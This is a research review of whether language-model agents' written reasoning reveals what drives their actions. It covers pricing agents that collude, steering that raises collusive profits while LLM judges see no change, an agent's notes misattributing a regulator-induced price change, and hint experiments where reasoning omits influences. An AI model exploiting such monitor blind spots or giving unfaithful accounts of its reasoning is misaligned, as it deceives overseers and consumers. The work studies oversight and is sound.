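Another way to test stated reasons is to compare the causes an agent mentions with the patterns in its behaviour. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, did this with nine language models in a pricing market like that of Fish and colleagues. Two firms set prices for 300 rounds, and each agent wrote out its reasoning before choosing a price. A separate model extracted every causal claim from this reasoning, for example that the competitor's price affects the agent's profit. Claims that appeared in at least five rounds became links in a "stated" graph.

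Lee and Park built a second graph from the prices, demand and profits. Their main test was Granger causality, which adds a link from one series to another if past values of the first improve predictions of the second. They compared the graphs on four variables: the agent's price, demand and profit, and its competitor's price. The structural match in the table combines the overlap in links with agreement on their direction, and a higher score means a closer match. Collusiveness is 0 when profits are at the competitive level and 1 when they equal the most a monopoly could earn.

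| Model | Collusiveness | Structural match | Intent divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

Across all nine models, the rank correlation between collusiveness and structural match was −0.30 (p = 0.43). Lee and Park conclude that reading the agents' reasoning is not enough to detect collusion. Nine models are too few to rule out a relationship. More importantly, the correlation measures whether more collusive models give less accurate accounts, not whether a collusive agent's account would reveal its collusion. Sonnet 4.5 was the most collusive model, and its text was fairly open about cooperating. Lee and Park accept that a regulator could have spotted this from the reasoning alone.

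The structural scores are also hard to interpret. In any market of this kind, price affects demand and demand affects profit, so an agent could match several links just by repeating textbook economics. Nisbett and Wilson found the same difficulty in people, whose explanations could be right because they were plausible. Comparing one model's reasoning with another model's prices would provide a useful baseline.

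Low scores can be misleading too. In a three-firm run that Lee and Park plot, Sonnet 4.5 reached a price near the monopoly level within 20 rounds and stayed there. A Granger test can detect almost nothing when prices barely move, so an agent could respond to its competitors exactly as it described and still appear to ignore them.

The last column, intent divergence, compares how often the language was cooperative, competitive or neutral with how often the pricing decisions were. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Because it compares totals over the whole run, an agent that wrote cooperatively in 100 rounds and priced cooperatively in a different 100 could still score 0. A low divergence therefore does not show that the text predicts the next price.

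### Large changes in reasoning, small changes in behaviour

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found that models' stated reasoning, as classified by a judge, responded to incentives far more than their choices did. Sixteen models had to name one thing of a given kind, such as a city or a colour. In the first condition, any valid answer was acceptable. In the second, the models were told that they would be rewarded only for matching another model's answer, and in the third, only for giving a different one. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted each reasoning text into one of eight categories without being told which model wrote it or under which condition.

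When models had to match, the categories of reasoning that reflect strategic thinking about matching rose by 68 percentage points, but the rate at which two copies of a model gave the same answer rose by only 14 points, from 58% to 72%. When models had to differ, the categories of reasoning about differing also rose by 68 points, while the rate of agreement fell by 31 points, to 27%.

These percentages measure different things, so their sizes are not strictly comparable. Agreement started at 58%, so it could not have risen by more than 42 points. The prompts may also account for some of the change in the text, because only the matching and differing prompts described a game and told the model to think thoroughly. Agreement depends on what both agents choose, so two copies might each decide to avoid famous cities and still pick the same obscure one. Each text would then accurately describe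 what the model was trying to do, but would not reliably predict whether it would succeed.

In a follow-up experiment, Ballestero and colleagues told the models that they were playing an exact copy of themselves. The judge then found much more reasoning about uniquely obvious answers in the matching condition, and more about choosing at random in the differing condition. Agreement changed by only about 2 points in each condition, and neither change was statistically significant. Models without built-in step-by-step reasoning did get better at differing, so the average understates the effect on some models. Still, a large change in judged reasoning does not guarantee a comparable change in behaviour. Likewise, the rise of 0.213 in resale speculation during bubbles does not show how much extra buying went with it.

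### Reports written for somebody else

In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez compared three kinds of text that an agent produced about the same decision in a pricing market with a simulated regulator: private notes, a public justification, and a structured flag on which the agent disclosed its own conduct. The regulator either only recorded the prices, asked for one revision, or vetoed prices outright.

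In some cases the public justification left out strategic content that appeared in the private notes, and in others the notes themselves did not make the strategy clear. The flag was the clearest of the three sources, but none of them reliably revealed how the agent understood the regulator's rule. For example, the veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, but in its notes the agent described the change as its own discovery about the market. A reader could predict the next price very well from notes like these, even though the notes gave the wrong reason for it.

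The traders' plans and insights are private working notes, so they may be less tailored to an audience than a public justification would be. But the agents write them to help themselves trade, and have no particular reason to record what an auditor would want to know.

Reports made after an outcome are another step removed from the decision. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) paired 800 Llama 3.3 70B agents in a foraging game where more rewarding locations were also more dangerous. Each partner picked one of nine locations, and the pair foraged at the midpoint between their choices. Afterwards, each agent divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner.

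Okada and colleagues used each agent's choices to estimate how much weight it gave to its partner's outcome. In an earlier human sample, people who gave their partners' outcomes more weight were less inclined to claim more credit for successes than blame for failures (r = −0.25). For the agents, the correlation was −0.15, or −0.04 (p = 0.25) after adjusting for how far apart the partners' choices were. They describe the agents' reports as largely unrelated to compromise and warn against relying on self-reports for oversight.

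The warning is sensible, but the result is fairly weak evidence about plans, because nobody asked the agents why they had chosen a location or where they would go next. The link in humans was also modest, since a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. The result does show that self-reports can look human in the aggregate, with the usual bias towards claiming credit, and still carry almost no information about which agents will accommodate their partners.

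### Prediction and shared causes

The traders' notes predict their orders in the following round, even when each trader is compared with its own average, and the auction plans predict bids almost to the dollar. The best case for treating prediction as validation starts with these results, because the notes could easily have failed to predict orders, for example if the model had written generic market commentary. The text could also plausibly influence actions, since the agents read their notes before acting again, and blanking both files harmed performance in the single-seller pricing test. This may be enough for a regulator who only wants early warning of what an agent will do, provided the relationship between text and action stays stable.

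Explaining behaviour is harder, because the text and the action may have a common cause. Suppose a trader sees prices rise in half of all rounds and fall in the other half. After a rise, it writes a buying plan 80% of the time and, independently, is a net buyer in the next round 80% of the time. After a fall, both figures are 20%. All its other plans are to sell. The plan has no effect on the order, because each depends only on the price.

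The trader nevertheless buys after 68% of its buying plans and only 32% of its selling plans. With the plans coded as 1 and −1, the regression coefficient is 0.18, which is between the trading study's estimates of 0.167 and 0.205. Those estimates may not have arisen this way, but their size doesn't rule it out.

The fixed effects would not solve this problem. Giving each trader its own baseline does not help, because the example involves a single trader. Round and simulation effects do not remove the common cause either, because prices can rise at different times in different runs. Each prompt contains the last three rounds of market history, so the same price rise can affect both a note and the next round's order.

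A stricter analysis would compare traders in the same market and round, and adjust for their cash, shares and previous orders. For instance, a trader that has run out of cash is unlikely to plan a purchase or make one. But the same model would still produce both the note and the order from much the same information, and no statistical adjustment can completely separate the note's effect on the order from the effect of that information. That requires an experiment in which the researcher changes only the note in the prompt.

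## Experiments that change the reasoning and observe the behaviour

The trader described earlier bases both its notes and its orders only on the latest price movement, and it buys after 68% of its buying plans but only 32% of its selling plans. Suppose an experimenter saves the state of the market after each round, replaces the trader's plan with one chosen by coin toss, and lets the model place its next order. Half of the inserted plans of each kind now follow a price rise and half follow a fall, so the trader buys after 50% of the buying plans and 50% of the selling plans (half of 80% plus half of 20%). The link between plan and order disappears because the plan never influenced the order. If it had, some of the difference would have remained.

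With a language model, a researcher can go back to the same moment as often as needed and change one thing each time, which isn't possible with people. Fish and colleagues discuss a survey of managers in which those with lower cognitive skills favoured undercutting competitors and also set lower prices in practice. The belief in undercutting may have led to the low prices, but lower skill could have produced both.

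### Replacing the notes

Fish and colleagues used this method to test whether fear of price wars helps keep prices high. They ran their pricing agents with two prompts. The profit prompt repeated that the goal was long-run profit, while the undercutting prompt added that charging less than the competitor usually increases sales. Under the profit prompt, prices ended up higher and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often.

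In the August 2026 version of the paper, the test covers 42 completed runs, 21 for each prompt. Fish and colleagues took three sentences from the agents' own plans that warned against starting a price war. They restored each run to its state just before a given period, replaced one agent's plans with one of these sentences, erased its insights, and had the model set a price. They did this for every sentence, run and agent in periods 2 to 13, which gave 3 × 42 × 2 × 12 = 3,024 new prices, and compared these with the original prices in the same periods.

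The new prices were 0.039 higher on average. On this scale the production cost is 1, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92, so the increase is roughly 4% of a monopolist's markup over cost (Fish and colleagues put it at about 5%). When they repeated the procedure with four sentences that recommended undercutting the competitor, prices fell by 0.038.

The undercutting test is important because the procedure changes more than one thing. An agent that suddenly has a single sentence for a plan and no insights might price differently whatever the sentence is. Suppose this disruption alone changes the price by d, a price-war sentence adds w, and an undercutting sentence subtracts u. Then

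d + w = 0.039 and d − u = −0.038, so w + u = 0.077.

The disruption cancels out, so the remaining 0.077 must come from the content of the sentences. It is unclear from the experiments how much of the 0.077 comes from each kind of sentence. If the disruption alone raised prices by 0.03, for example, the price-war sentences would have added only 0.009. A third set of runs with an irrelevant sentence would measure the effect of the disruption alone.

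The effects also differed between the two prompts:

| Inserted sentence | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.050 | −0.025 |
| Gap between the two | 0.070 | 0.083 |

Fish and colleagues conclude that agents with the profit prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars, so a reminder changed little, while agents with the other prompt were already inclined to undercut. The last row fits this explanation, since both groups responded to the content of the sentences by a similar amount but started with different inclinations.

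Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the plans mention a price war, about one in 370, so such sentences can't directly account for much of the high pricing. Fish and colleagues think the profit prompt leads the agents to avoid price wars, usually without mentioning it in their plans. If so, a judge that scored the plans for fear of price wars would give most of them a zero, even if that fear was affecting the price.

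Stated reasoning can also change while behaviour stays almost the same. In a further experiment, Fish and colleagues changed the undercutting prompt, telling agents to prefer early profits to later ones. Plans written under the new prompt were 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars, but the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 before. Perhaps the greater concern pushed prices up while the preference for early profits pushed them down. An auditor who saw only the plans would have expected prices to rise.

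Text replacement is still the best evidence that agents act on their notes. I expect the p-values (below 0.0001) to overstate the certainty somewhat, since thousands of prices come from only 42 runs, but the opposite signs are hard to explain otherwise.

 

This result is weaker evidence about reasons, because the inserted sentences combine a recommended action (don't cut prices drastically) with a reason for it (a price war would hurt profits), and the agents may simply have followed the recommendation. To test the reason, an experimenter would keep the action fixed and change only the justification. In the trading market, for example, one version of a plan could recommend buying because the price is below 14, and another because the price is rising. If the stated reason matters, then as the price rises past 14, traders with the first plan should stop buying and traders with the second should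 continue.

The replacement experiments also used an old model, GPT-4. Fish and colleagues reran the pricing game on GPT-5.2 in February 2026 and again found prices well above the competitive level, but they report only prices and profits for that model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reran the game on DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit prompt again produced higher prices than the undercutting prompt, but only about 5% of its runs exceeded the monopoly price, and the average price under the undercutting prompt was below the competitive level. The influence of a given sentence in the reasoning could vary between models as much as these prices do.

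### Changing the instructions

Ouyang and Sui intervened one step earlier, by changing the instructions. For each of their twenty mechanisms, they wrote one prompt that encouraged it and one that discouraged it, and gave the same prompt to every trader in a market. For momentum, they told traders either to chase price trends more aggressively or to give recent trends less weight and concentrate on the fundamental value.

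Ouyang and Sui probably report average market prices, although they describe the results as changes in the mechanisms themselves, for example that the resale speculation feature "increases by 5.07". The judge's scores can't go above 1, so they can't increase by 5.07. The benchmark is also 16.96 for all twenty mechanisms, and twenty different average scores are unlikely to be identical. A price of 16.96 would be 2.96 above the fundamental value of 14, and the discussion of the results also mentions a comparison with the fundamental value.

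The table below compares the price changes with the audit's findings for eight of the mechanisms. The audit column gives the difference in the insights between bubble rounds and other rounds.

| Mechanism | Audit difference | Price change when amplified | Price change when suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New-era thinking | 0.000 | +5.57 | −2.04 |
| Momentum | +0.181 | +5.32 | −1.51 |
| Resale speculation | +0.213 | +5.07 | −1.52 |
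| Feedback trading | +0.021 | +3.63 | −1.56 |
| Synchronisation risk | +0.047 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Statistical testing | +0.094 | −1.29 | −0.22 |
| Disposition effect | +0.060 | −1.73 | −0.51 |
| Loss aversion | −0.038 | −2.87 | −0.16 |

The audit and the experiment both give strong results for momentum and resale speculation, which supports Ouyang and Sui's account of the bubbles. However, the correlation between the audit difference and the effect of amplification is about 0.5 across all twenty mechanisms but roughly zero across the other eighteen.

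The most striking mismatch is in new-era thinking. The judge found almost none of it in the notes, but encouraging it raised the price more than encouraging anything else, nearly tripling the overpricing from 2.96 to 8.53.

These results don't contradict each other, because a mechanism can be rare but have a large effect where it occurs. Suppose one belief appears in 1% of traders and makes each of them willing to pay 10 units more, while another appears in 60% and makes each willing to pay 2 units more. The first adds 0.1 to the average willingness to pay and the second adds 1.2. The common belief therefore explains far more of the existing overpricing, but if a prompt gave every trader the rare belief, that belief would add 10 to the average. New-era thinking may be like the rare belief, in that it played little or no part in the original bubbles but could cause a large one if something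 induced it.

A mechanism can also be more common in bubbles because the bubble causes it. Statistical testing has the third-largest audit difference, but encouraging it did not raise prices, and the estimated effect is slightly negative (t = −1.55). Traders probably compare the price with a threshold more often when it looks too high. The disposition effect was also more prominent in the notes during bubbles, and Ouyang and Sui suggest that it distorts supply and demand further, but encouraging it was followed, if anything, by lower prices (t = −1.83). This makes sense, because traders who sell as soon as they have a gain add to the supply of shares when the price is rising.

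The suppression results need more caution. All twenty suppressing prompts lowered the average price, although many of the changes were too small to distinguish from zero. Discouraging new-era thinking lowered it by 2.04 (t = −3.55), even though the notes contained almost none. The suppressing prompts probably had other effects too. Ouyang and Sui say these prompts redirected traders towards fundamentals, statistical discipline and risk control. A reminder that the share is worth 14 could lower prices regardless of which mechanism the prompt named. Ouyang and Sui do not print the prompts, so readers can't check how much the wording overlapped or whether some prompts were more forceful than others.

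They also do not report how the judge scored the notes that traders wrote under the new prompts. Without those scores, the experiment shows that the instructions affected prices, but not that they did so by changing the reasoning as intended. A prompt's effect can differ greatly from what its wording suggests. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), Riemer, Tosato and colleagues told pricing agents to maximise profit and avoid collusion. The average price rose from 1.67 to 1.90, close to the monopoly level, but profits fell, so the agents were not colluding more successfully.

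Suppressing extrapolation lowered the average price to 14.73, which removed about three-quarters of the overpricing. That may be enough for a regulator who wants to reduce overpricing, but the missing step matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to know whether the judge's scores identify causes.

### Changing the model's internal activations

Riemer and colleagues' main experiment used steering, which changes a model's internal computation without editing its instructions or its text. As a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that determine the next word. Steering adds a fixed adjustment to these numbers, which researchers can make stronger or weaker. Riemer and colleagues steered small agents based on DeepSeek-R1 in a pricing game like that of Fish and colleagues. The agents reasoned at length before setting each price but kept no plans or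 insights between periods.

A judge then read the reasoning and answered yes or no to whether the agent was colluding with its competitor. Riemer and colleagues recorded the probability the judge assigned to "yes" and also had it estimate whether the reasoning favoured a price increase. In the table, a profit gain of 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level.

| Steering | Average price | Profit gain | Judged collusion | Judged price increase |
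|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 1.494 | 0.01 | 32.4% | 49.5% |
| None | 1.669 | 0.44 | 34.3% | 54.9% |
| +50 | 1.766 | 0.78 | 33.7% | 54.4% |

Steering raised the agents' profits from almost the level of perfect competition to most of the way to the monopoly level, while the judged probability of collusion barely changed. Riemer and colleagues repeated the analysis with seven judges from several model families and found a correlation of 0.025 (p = 0.867) between steering strength and judged collusion. When the judges gave a rating from 1 to 10 instead, the correlation was −0.277 (p = 0.054), in the wrong direction. No individual judge tracked the shift either, so the result is not due to one poor judge or to averaging lenient judges with strict ones.

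The judges could detect some collusion. In another part of the study, explicitly telling agents to collude significantly affected how collusive their reasoning looked to the judges. This makes the steering result more worrying, because it suggests that a judge can pass a sensible check on obvious cases and still miss a large change in behaviour.

Riemer and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion, that the reasoning was "never a reliable indicator" of the computation behind the prices. They argue that regulators should therefore certify pricing agents on their behaviour alone. The experiment supports part of this by showing that behaviour can change a lot without these judges detecting a change in the reasoning, so a reassuring score cannot rule out collusion.

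The text may still carry information. The judges answered a question about collusion, an abstract and partly legal idea, and the reasoning may have changed in other ways. The judged probability of a price increase rose with steering strength (correlation 0.771, p = 0.042), but this is weak evidence because Riemer and colleagues calculated a dozen such correlations and one could easily reach that level by chance. Some of the reasoning also named specific prices, such as $1.49, and a program that extracted those figures might have tracked the shift better than any of the judges. An audit built on abstract mechanisms could miss similar shifts.

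Steering also intervenes directly on the model's computation, which no ordinary prompt or market event does. The reasoning may therefore reveal the influences an agent normally responds to, even if it does not reveal steering. A fairer test of everyday monitoring would collect many unsteered runs and check whether the reasoning differs between the more and less collusive ones.

The text-replacement result is hard to reconcile with the broad conclusion that the text had nothing to do with the computation behind the price, because inserting a different sentence moved prices in the direction that sentence recommended. The two experiments are compatible if the text is one of several influences on the price. Changing the text would then change the price, but another influence could also change the price while leaving the text much the same.

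The sizes of the effects are consistent with this, but the set-ups were very different. Steering moved the average price by 0.27 between its two extremes, while the price gap between price-war and undercutting sentences was 0.077. Fish and colleagues changed a note once and measured the next price, whereas Riemer and colleagues steered both agents throughout 300 periods, long enough for each agent's prices to influence the other's. The models and the kind of text also differed. Running both interventions on the same agents would be useful, as would steering agents that keep notes like those of Ouyang and Sui's traders.

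### Planting a hint and looking for an admission

Hint experiments reverse this procedure by changing the model's answer and examining the reasoning. The researcher plants a known influence on the answer, confirms that the answer changed, and checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the influence. In an early version from 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts and found that models rarely mentioned these features, even when the features changed the answer. Chen and colleagues tested newer reasoning models in 2025 and reported the widely cited finding that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints only 39% of the time.

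Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, showed how much such a figure depends on who or what checks the reasoning. He gave twelve open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints that pointed to a particular wrong answer. In one type of hint, a professor suggested the answer. He kept the 10,276 cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and applied three classifiers to the same reasoning texts:

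- A search for 38 patterns of words, such as a reference to the professor's suggestion, found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases.
- A pipeline that used the same search, then sent the remaining cases to a panel of three language models, found one in 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, found one in 69.7%.

The overall figures hide much larger disagreements about particular hints. The table compares the pipeline with Sonnet.

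| Type of hint | Pipeline | Sonnet | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (a suggestion from somebody else) | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Consistency (the model's supposed earlier answer) | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata (information attached to the question) | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Unethical | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

For sycophancy hints, the pipeline labelled 883 cases as acknowledgements that Sonnet did not, while the reverse happened in only 2. Random mistakes would not be so one-sided. The choice of classifier also changed the faithfulness ranking of the twelve models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the pipeline but seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

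Young's figures for the word search are inconsistent, because the rates for the five types of hint imply an overall rate of about 82%, not 74.4%. The figures for the pipeline and Sonnet add up, so the comparison between those two is more reliable.

Young traces much of the disagreement to reasoning in which the model says that the professor suggested B and that its own careful analysis also led to B. The word search counts this as an acknowledgement because it mentions the professor, but Sonnet does not, because the model presents its own analysis as the reason. Young considers both readings defensible and does not say which classifier is correct. He had no human labels to compare them with.

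Which of the two readings is more useful depends on the purpose. A mention of the hint may be enough to show that a monitor could have noticed it, but not that the reasoning reflects what produced the answer. The model in this example gave a different answer without the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false, even though it mentioned the professor. Some of the 10,276 switches may have had other causes, because almost any change to a prompt can alter an answer, but this is unlikely to explain most of them.

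The same distinction makes Chen and colleagues' figure of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 hard to interpret. Young reports 94.8% for the model with his pipeline and 74.8% with Sonnet. Chen and colleagues used a different prompt, model version and classifier, so the gap is not due to the classifier alone. Young also describes the 39% once as a figure for hints in general and once as a figure for sycophancy hints only. It would be unwise to treat any of these numbers as the faithfulness of DeepSeek-R1.

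Hint experiments are also better at exposing unfaithful reasoning than at confirming faithful reasoning. Reasoning that leaves out a planted hint that changed the answer is missing an important part of the explanation, but reasoning that mentions the hint could still be wrong elsewhere. Young suggests deleting the sentences about the hint and checking whether the answer changes, which would combine the hint experiment with text replacement.

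The same test would work on traders. If replaying a decision with a different purchase price changes the order, the experimenter only has to check whether the trader's notes give the purchase price as a reason. This would measure how often traders admit to the disposition effect when it demonstrably affected them. The result would still depend on whether the judge is told to look for any mention of the purchase price or only for mentions that give it as a reason. A trader might write, "I bought at 15, and at 18 the share is well above its value, so I will sell." This would count as an admission only under the first instruction.

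## Comparing the judge with human coders and with fixed rules

Human readers could help decide whether a trader's sentence gives the purchase price as a reason, but Ouyang and Sui report no human coding of the traders' notes, so their paper doesn't show how often a person applying the same twenty definitions would give the same scores as the judge.

Human coding tests only whether the judge reads the notes correctly, not whether a note reflects what produced the trade. In other studies, agreement between automated and human coding ranges from near-perfect to no better than chance. Much of this variation comes from what the coders had to label.

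### Drawing and coding the sample

In a typical check, at least two people each code the same sample of texts, using the same written definitions as the judge. The coders should not see the judge's labels, each other's labels, or the outcome that the study will compare the labels with. The researchers measure how well the coders agree, settle the disagreements to produce a reference coding, and compare the judge's labels with it. If they also use the sample to improve the judge's prompt, they need a fresh sample for the final comparison, because the new prompt may fit peculiarities of the first sample.

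Rare mechanisms make sampling difficult. If a mechanism appears in 2% of notes, a random sample of 200 contains about four examples, and a single mistake changes the judge's estimated sensitivity by 25 percentage points. Researchers therefore often include extra notes that the judge has flagged. This is sensible, but they then have to weight the results, as an invented example with 10,000 notes shows:

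| Judge's label | All notes | Notes a person coded | Mechanism found | Estimated total with mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 200 | 100 | 80 | 160 |
| Absent | 9,800 | 100 | 2 | 196 |

Within the coded sample, the judge caught 80 of the 82 notes that contained the mechanism, a sensitivity of 98%. Across all 10,000 notes, it caught an estimated 160 of 356, or 45%. The second figure is the relevant one, but it is very uncertain because the estimate of 196 missed notes is extrapolated from only two in the sample. A check for missed cases has to include many notes that the judge scored as zero. For example, the judge seems to have found no new-era thinking in any of the traders' insights. If people read 300 randomly chosen insights and also found none, they could be about 95% confident that it appears in fewer than 1% of them.

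Leaving texts out can also distort a comparison. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) compared AI models with 1,201 people who played the role of financial adviser. After an investor pushed back against a fraud warning, each person wrote a reply and reported whether they were still warning the investor. When the investor had seemed enthusiastic from the start, about 16% said they had stopped, but a judge that read the replies classified 4–12% as having stopped, depending on the type of fraud.

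The judge may have classified the usable replies quite accurately, even though it appears to have missed many cases. Its figures exclude the 29% of people whose replies were off topic, too short or contained no assessment, and about 35% of this group said they had stopped warning. If the self-reported figure of 16% covers everybody, this group accounts for roughly 10 of the 16 percentage points, and the rate among the remaining people is about 9%, which is within the judge's range. Powdthavee attributes the unusable replies to disengagement and relies mainly on the self-reports.

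### Agreement between people as the benchmark

A kappa of 0.6 between a judge and a person is disappointing if two people reach 0.9 on the same texts, but it is about as much as anyone could expect if two people also reach only 0.6. Low agreement between people often means that the definitions are vague or the texts contain too little information, and a better judge can't fix either problem.

Anwar and Georgalos (2026) used this benchmark in *Playing Against the Machine*, a study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In most conditions, people could chat with their partner, which was either GPT-5.2 or another person. The researchers wanted to know which strategies were stated in the messages, such as copying the partner's last move or never cooperating again after a defection.

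Their classifier is not a language-model judge. It is a program of 357 lines that matches about 1,150 variants of wording, so it always gives the same text the same label. To test it, they drew 200 chat episodes, of which 150 represented the whole collection and 50 were difficult or especially informative. This gave them 386 items to code, with each speaker's messages in an episode counted as one item. The two authors coded every item independently, without seeing the experimental condition, the speaker's identity or the moves in the game. They developed the program on half of the episodes and used the other half once, for the final test:

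| Code | Program and human reference | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Stated strategy | 87.4% (kappa 0.762) | 77.3% (kappa 0.601) |
| Punishment threat | 98.0% (0.952) | 94.4% (0.863) |
| Payoff reasoning | 90.9% (0.785) | 80.8% (0.447) |
| Conditional cooperation | 92.4% (0.814) | 94.4% (0.868) |
| Belief prediction | 97.5% (−0.008) | 98.5% (−0.007) |

Anwar and Georgalos count a code as passing if the program agrees with the human reference at least as well as the two human coders agree with each other. Ten of the thirteen codes pass. Belief prediction, the most instructive failure, has raw agreement of about 98%, but only because the code is so rare. Neither the program nor the human coders identified it better than chance, and Anwar and Georgalos sensibly don't interpret it.

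This standard is easier to meet than it looks, because the program is compared with a reference from which the coders have removed some of their mistakes, while each person is compared with another person's uncorrected labels. Suppose two people each label a yes-or-no code correctly 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 82% of items (both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%). If the reference were perfect, a program that is right 85% of the time would beat that 82% despite being less accurate than either person. Also comparing each person's original labels with the final reference would show whether a program that meets the standard is less accurate than the coders.

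The reference labels may also be biased towards the program. The appendix says the coders settled their disagreements using only the messages and the codebook (the written definitions). But it also says they reviewed the phrases the program had matched when settling borderline cases. If they did this before finalizing the reference labels, the program's agreement with those labels is probably too high.

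As a side check, Anwar and Georgalos also had Claude Opus 5 code the 286 items from the repeated-chat condition with the same codebook. For the stated strategy, Claude's kappa with the human reference was 0.638, while the two human coders' kappa with each other on those items was 0.620. This is encouraging for language-model judges, although a strategy such as copying the partner's last move is defined much more precisely than most of the mechanisms in the trading audit.

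One of the study's main findings was that players almost always kept promises to cooperate but often failed to carry out threats. This finding held whether the labels came from humans or the program. Players carried out 14 of 23 threats according to the human labels and 9 of 19 according to the program's, and promises were far more reliable in both cases.

### A judge against keyword rules

*Engineering Simplicity* contains the closest test to the trading audit, because its auction agents' plans are also working notes and many of the labels concern the agents' reasoning. A keyword program checks each plan for eighteen features, such as worry about overpaying, and then uses an ordered list of rules to give it one of ten labels. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, relabelled a sample of 2,573 plans. It received each plan's text and the auction type, but not the bid, the item's value, the model's name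 or the program's label.

The judge and the program chose the same label, out of ten, for 43% of the plans, with a kappa of 0.36. Merging two pairs of similar labels raised kappa to 0.45. When only the broad groups were compared, agreement was 64% and kappa was 0.55, so *Engineering Simplicity* reports frequencies only for those groups.

One of the largest disagreements was over whether agents planned to bid low to keep a profit margin or to avoid overpaying. The judge gave the same label to only 6% of the plans that the program labelled as avoiding overpayment. One plan quoted in the appendix helps explain why. An agent with an item worth $44 planned to bid $43.90, both to make sure of a profit and to avoid risking a loss. Either label is defensible, but each coder had to choose one. Merging the labels removes the disagreement but loses the distinction. A trading audit that tries to separate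 loss aversion from an ordinary wish for profit faces a similar difficulty. If the judge scores each mechanism separately, it no longer has to choose one reason, but it still has to decide how strongly a wish to avoid losses indicates loss aversion.

The definition of a mechanism can matter even more than the choice of coder. The keyword program looked for plans that echoed the idea that your bid determines whether you win but not what you pay, and it found 3 among 21,990. The judge looked more broadly for plans that explained why bidding the item's true value is safe. It found them in 2.7% of plans from the four main models, a rate about 200 times higher. The comparison is rough because the judge's sample deliberately included plans with each of the program's labels and so did not mirror the full collection. Both results suggest that such reasoning was uncommon in those models, which included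 GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Among four newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the judge found it in 45% of plans.

This gap affects one of the main findings. When *Engineering Simplicity* added to the prompt a short explanation of why truthful bidding is safe, the average bidding error fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Yet none of the 600 plans written under that prompt contained the narrow pattern, and mentions of the correct payment rule did not increase either. The analysis of the prompts used only the keyword features, not the judge's broader question, so the agents may have explained the safety of truthful bidding more often in words that the program didn't recognise.

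Since both codings come from machines, a kappa of 0.36 does not show which one is wrong. The keyword program makes some mistakes because it ignores negation. In 198 of the 558 GPT-5 plans that stated how to bid, it wrongly reported a conflict between the plan and the actual bid. These plans mentioned bidding below the item's value only to reject the idea, and all of the bids were within $0.50 of that value. The judge may also make mistakes, and these would be harder to find because its labels do not come from a fixed rule that a reader can inspect.

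*Engineering Simplicity* includes a protocol for a person to label about 100 plans, but states that nobody has yet done so. If the plans were spread evenly over ten labels, each label would have only about ten. That sample might be enough to test the broad groups but not the individual labels.

### Visible actions and inferred motives

Agreement is much higher when the judge labels what an agent does. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to label the steps agents took while repairing software and completing command-line tasks. Three people also labelled 15,610 items from 200 runs. Overall, they agreed with the judge on about 94% of items, with an average kappa of 0.93. The ranges in the table show the lowest and highest results among the three.

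| What the judge labelled | Items | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of each step in a software repair | 10,254 | 92.7–99.0% | 0.881–0.984 |
| Type of each terminal action | 5,306 | 79.8–97.3% | 0.758–0.965 |
| Stage at which a failed repair first went wrong | 50 | 87.5–100% | 0.813–1.000 |

Most of these labels depend on visible actions. An agent that searches the files is usually looking for the relevant code, and one that runs a standard testing program is testing. A simple list matching commands to labels could be used to assign many of them without a language model. Diagnosing a failed repair takes more judgement, but here the judge also received the list of files that the correct solution changed, which is close to having part of the answer.

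A motive has no such answer key. In the earlier example of a trader who plans to buy now and sell by round 15, the planned actions are easy to label, but the reason for them is not. In the trading taxonomy, a coder can check whether a note compares the price with a threshold, which earns half marks for statistical testing, but identifying overconfidence or loss aversion takes much more interpretation. A judge's kappa of 0.93 on terminal commands and software repairs is therefore little reason to expect the same agreement on those two mechanisms.

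The coding-agent study also lacks a human benchmark, because each person labelled a different third of the runs. One person agreed with the judge on 79.8% of terminal actions and another on 97.3%. The first person may have understood the labels differently, or may have had harder runs on which the judge made more mistakes. Fan and colleagues could have separated these explanations by giving all three people some of the same runs. The large number of items also makes the results look somewhat more precise than they are, since a judge that misreads one agent's habit can repeat the mistake dozens of times in a single run.

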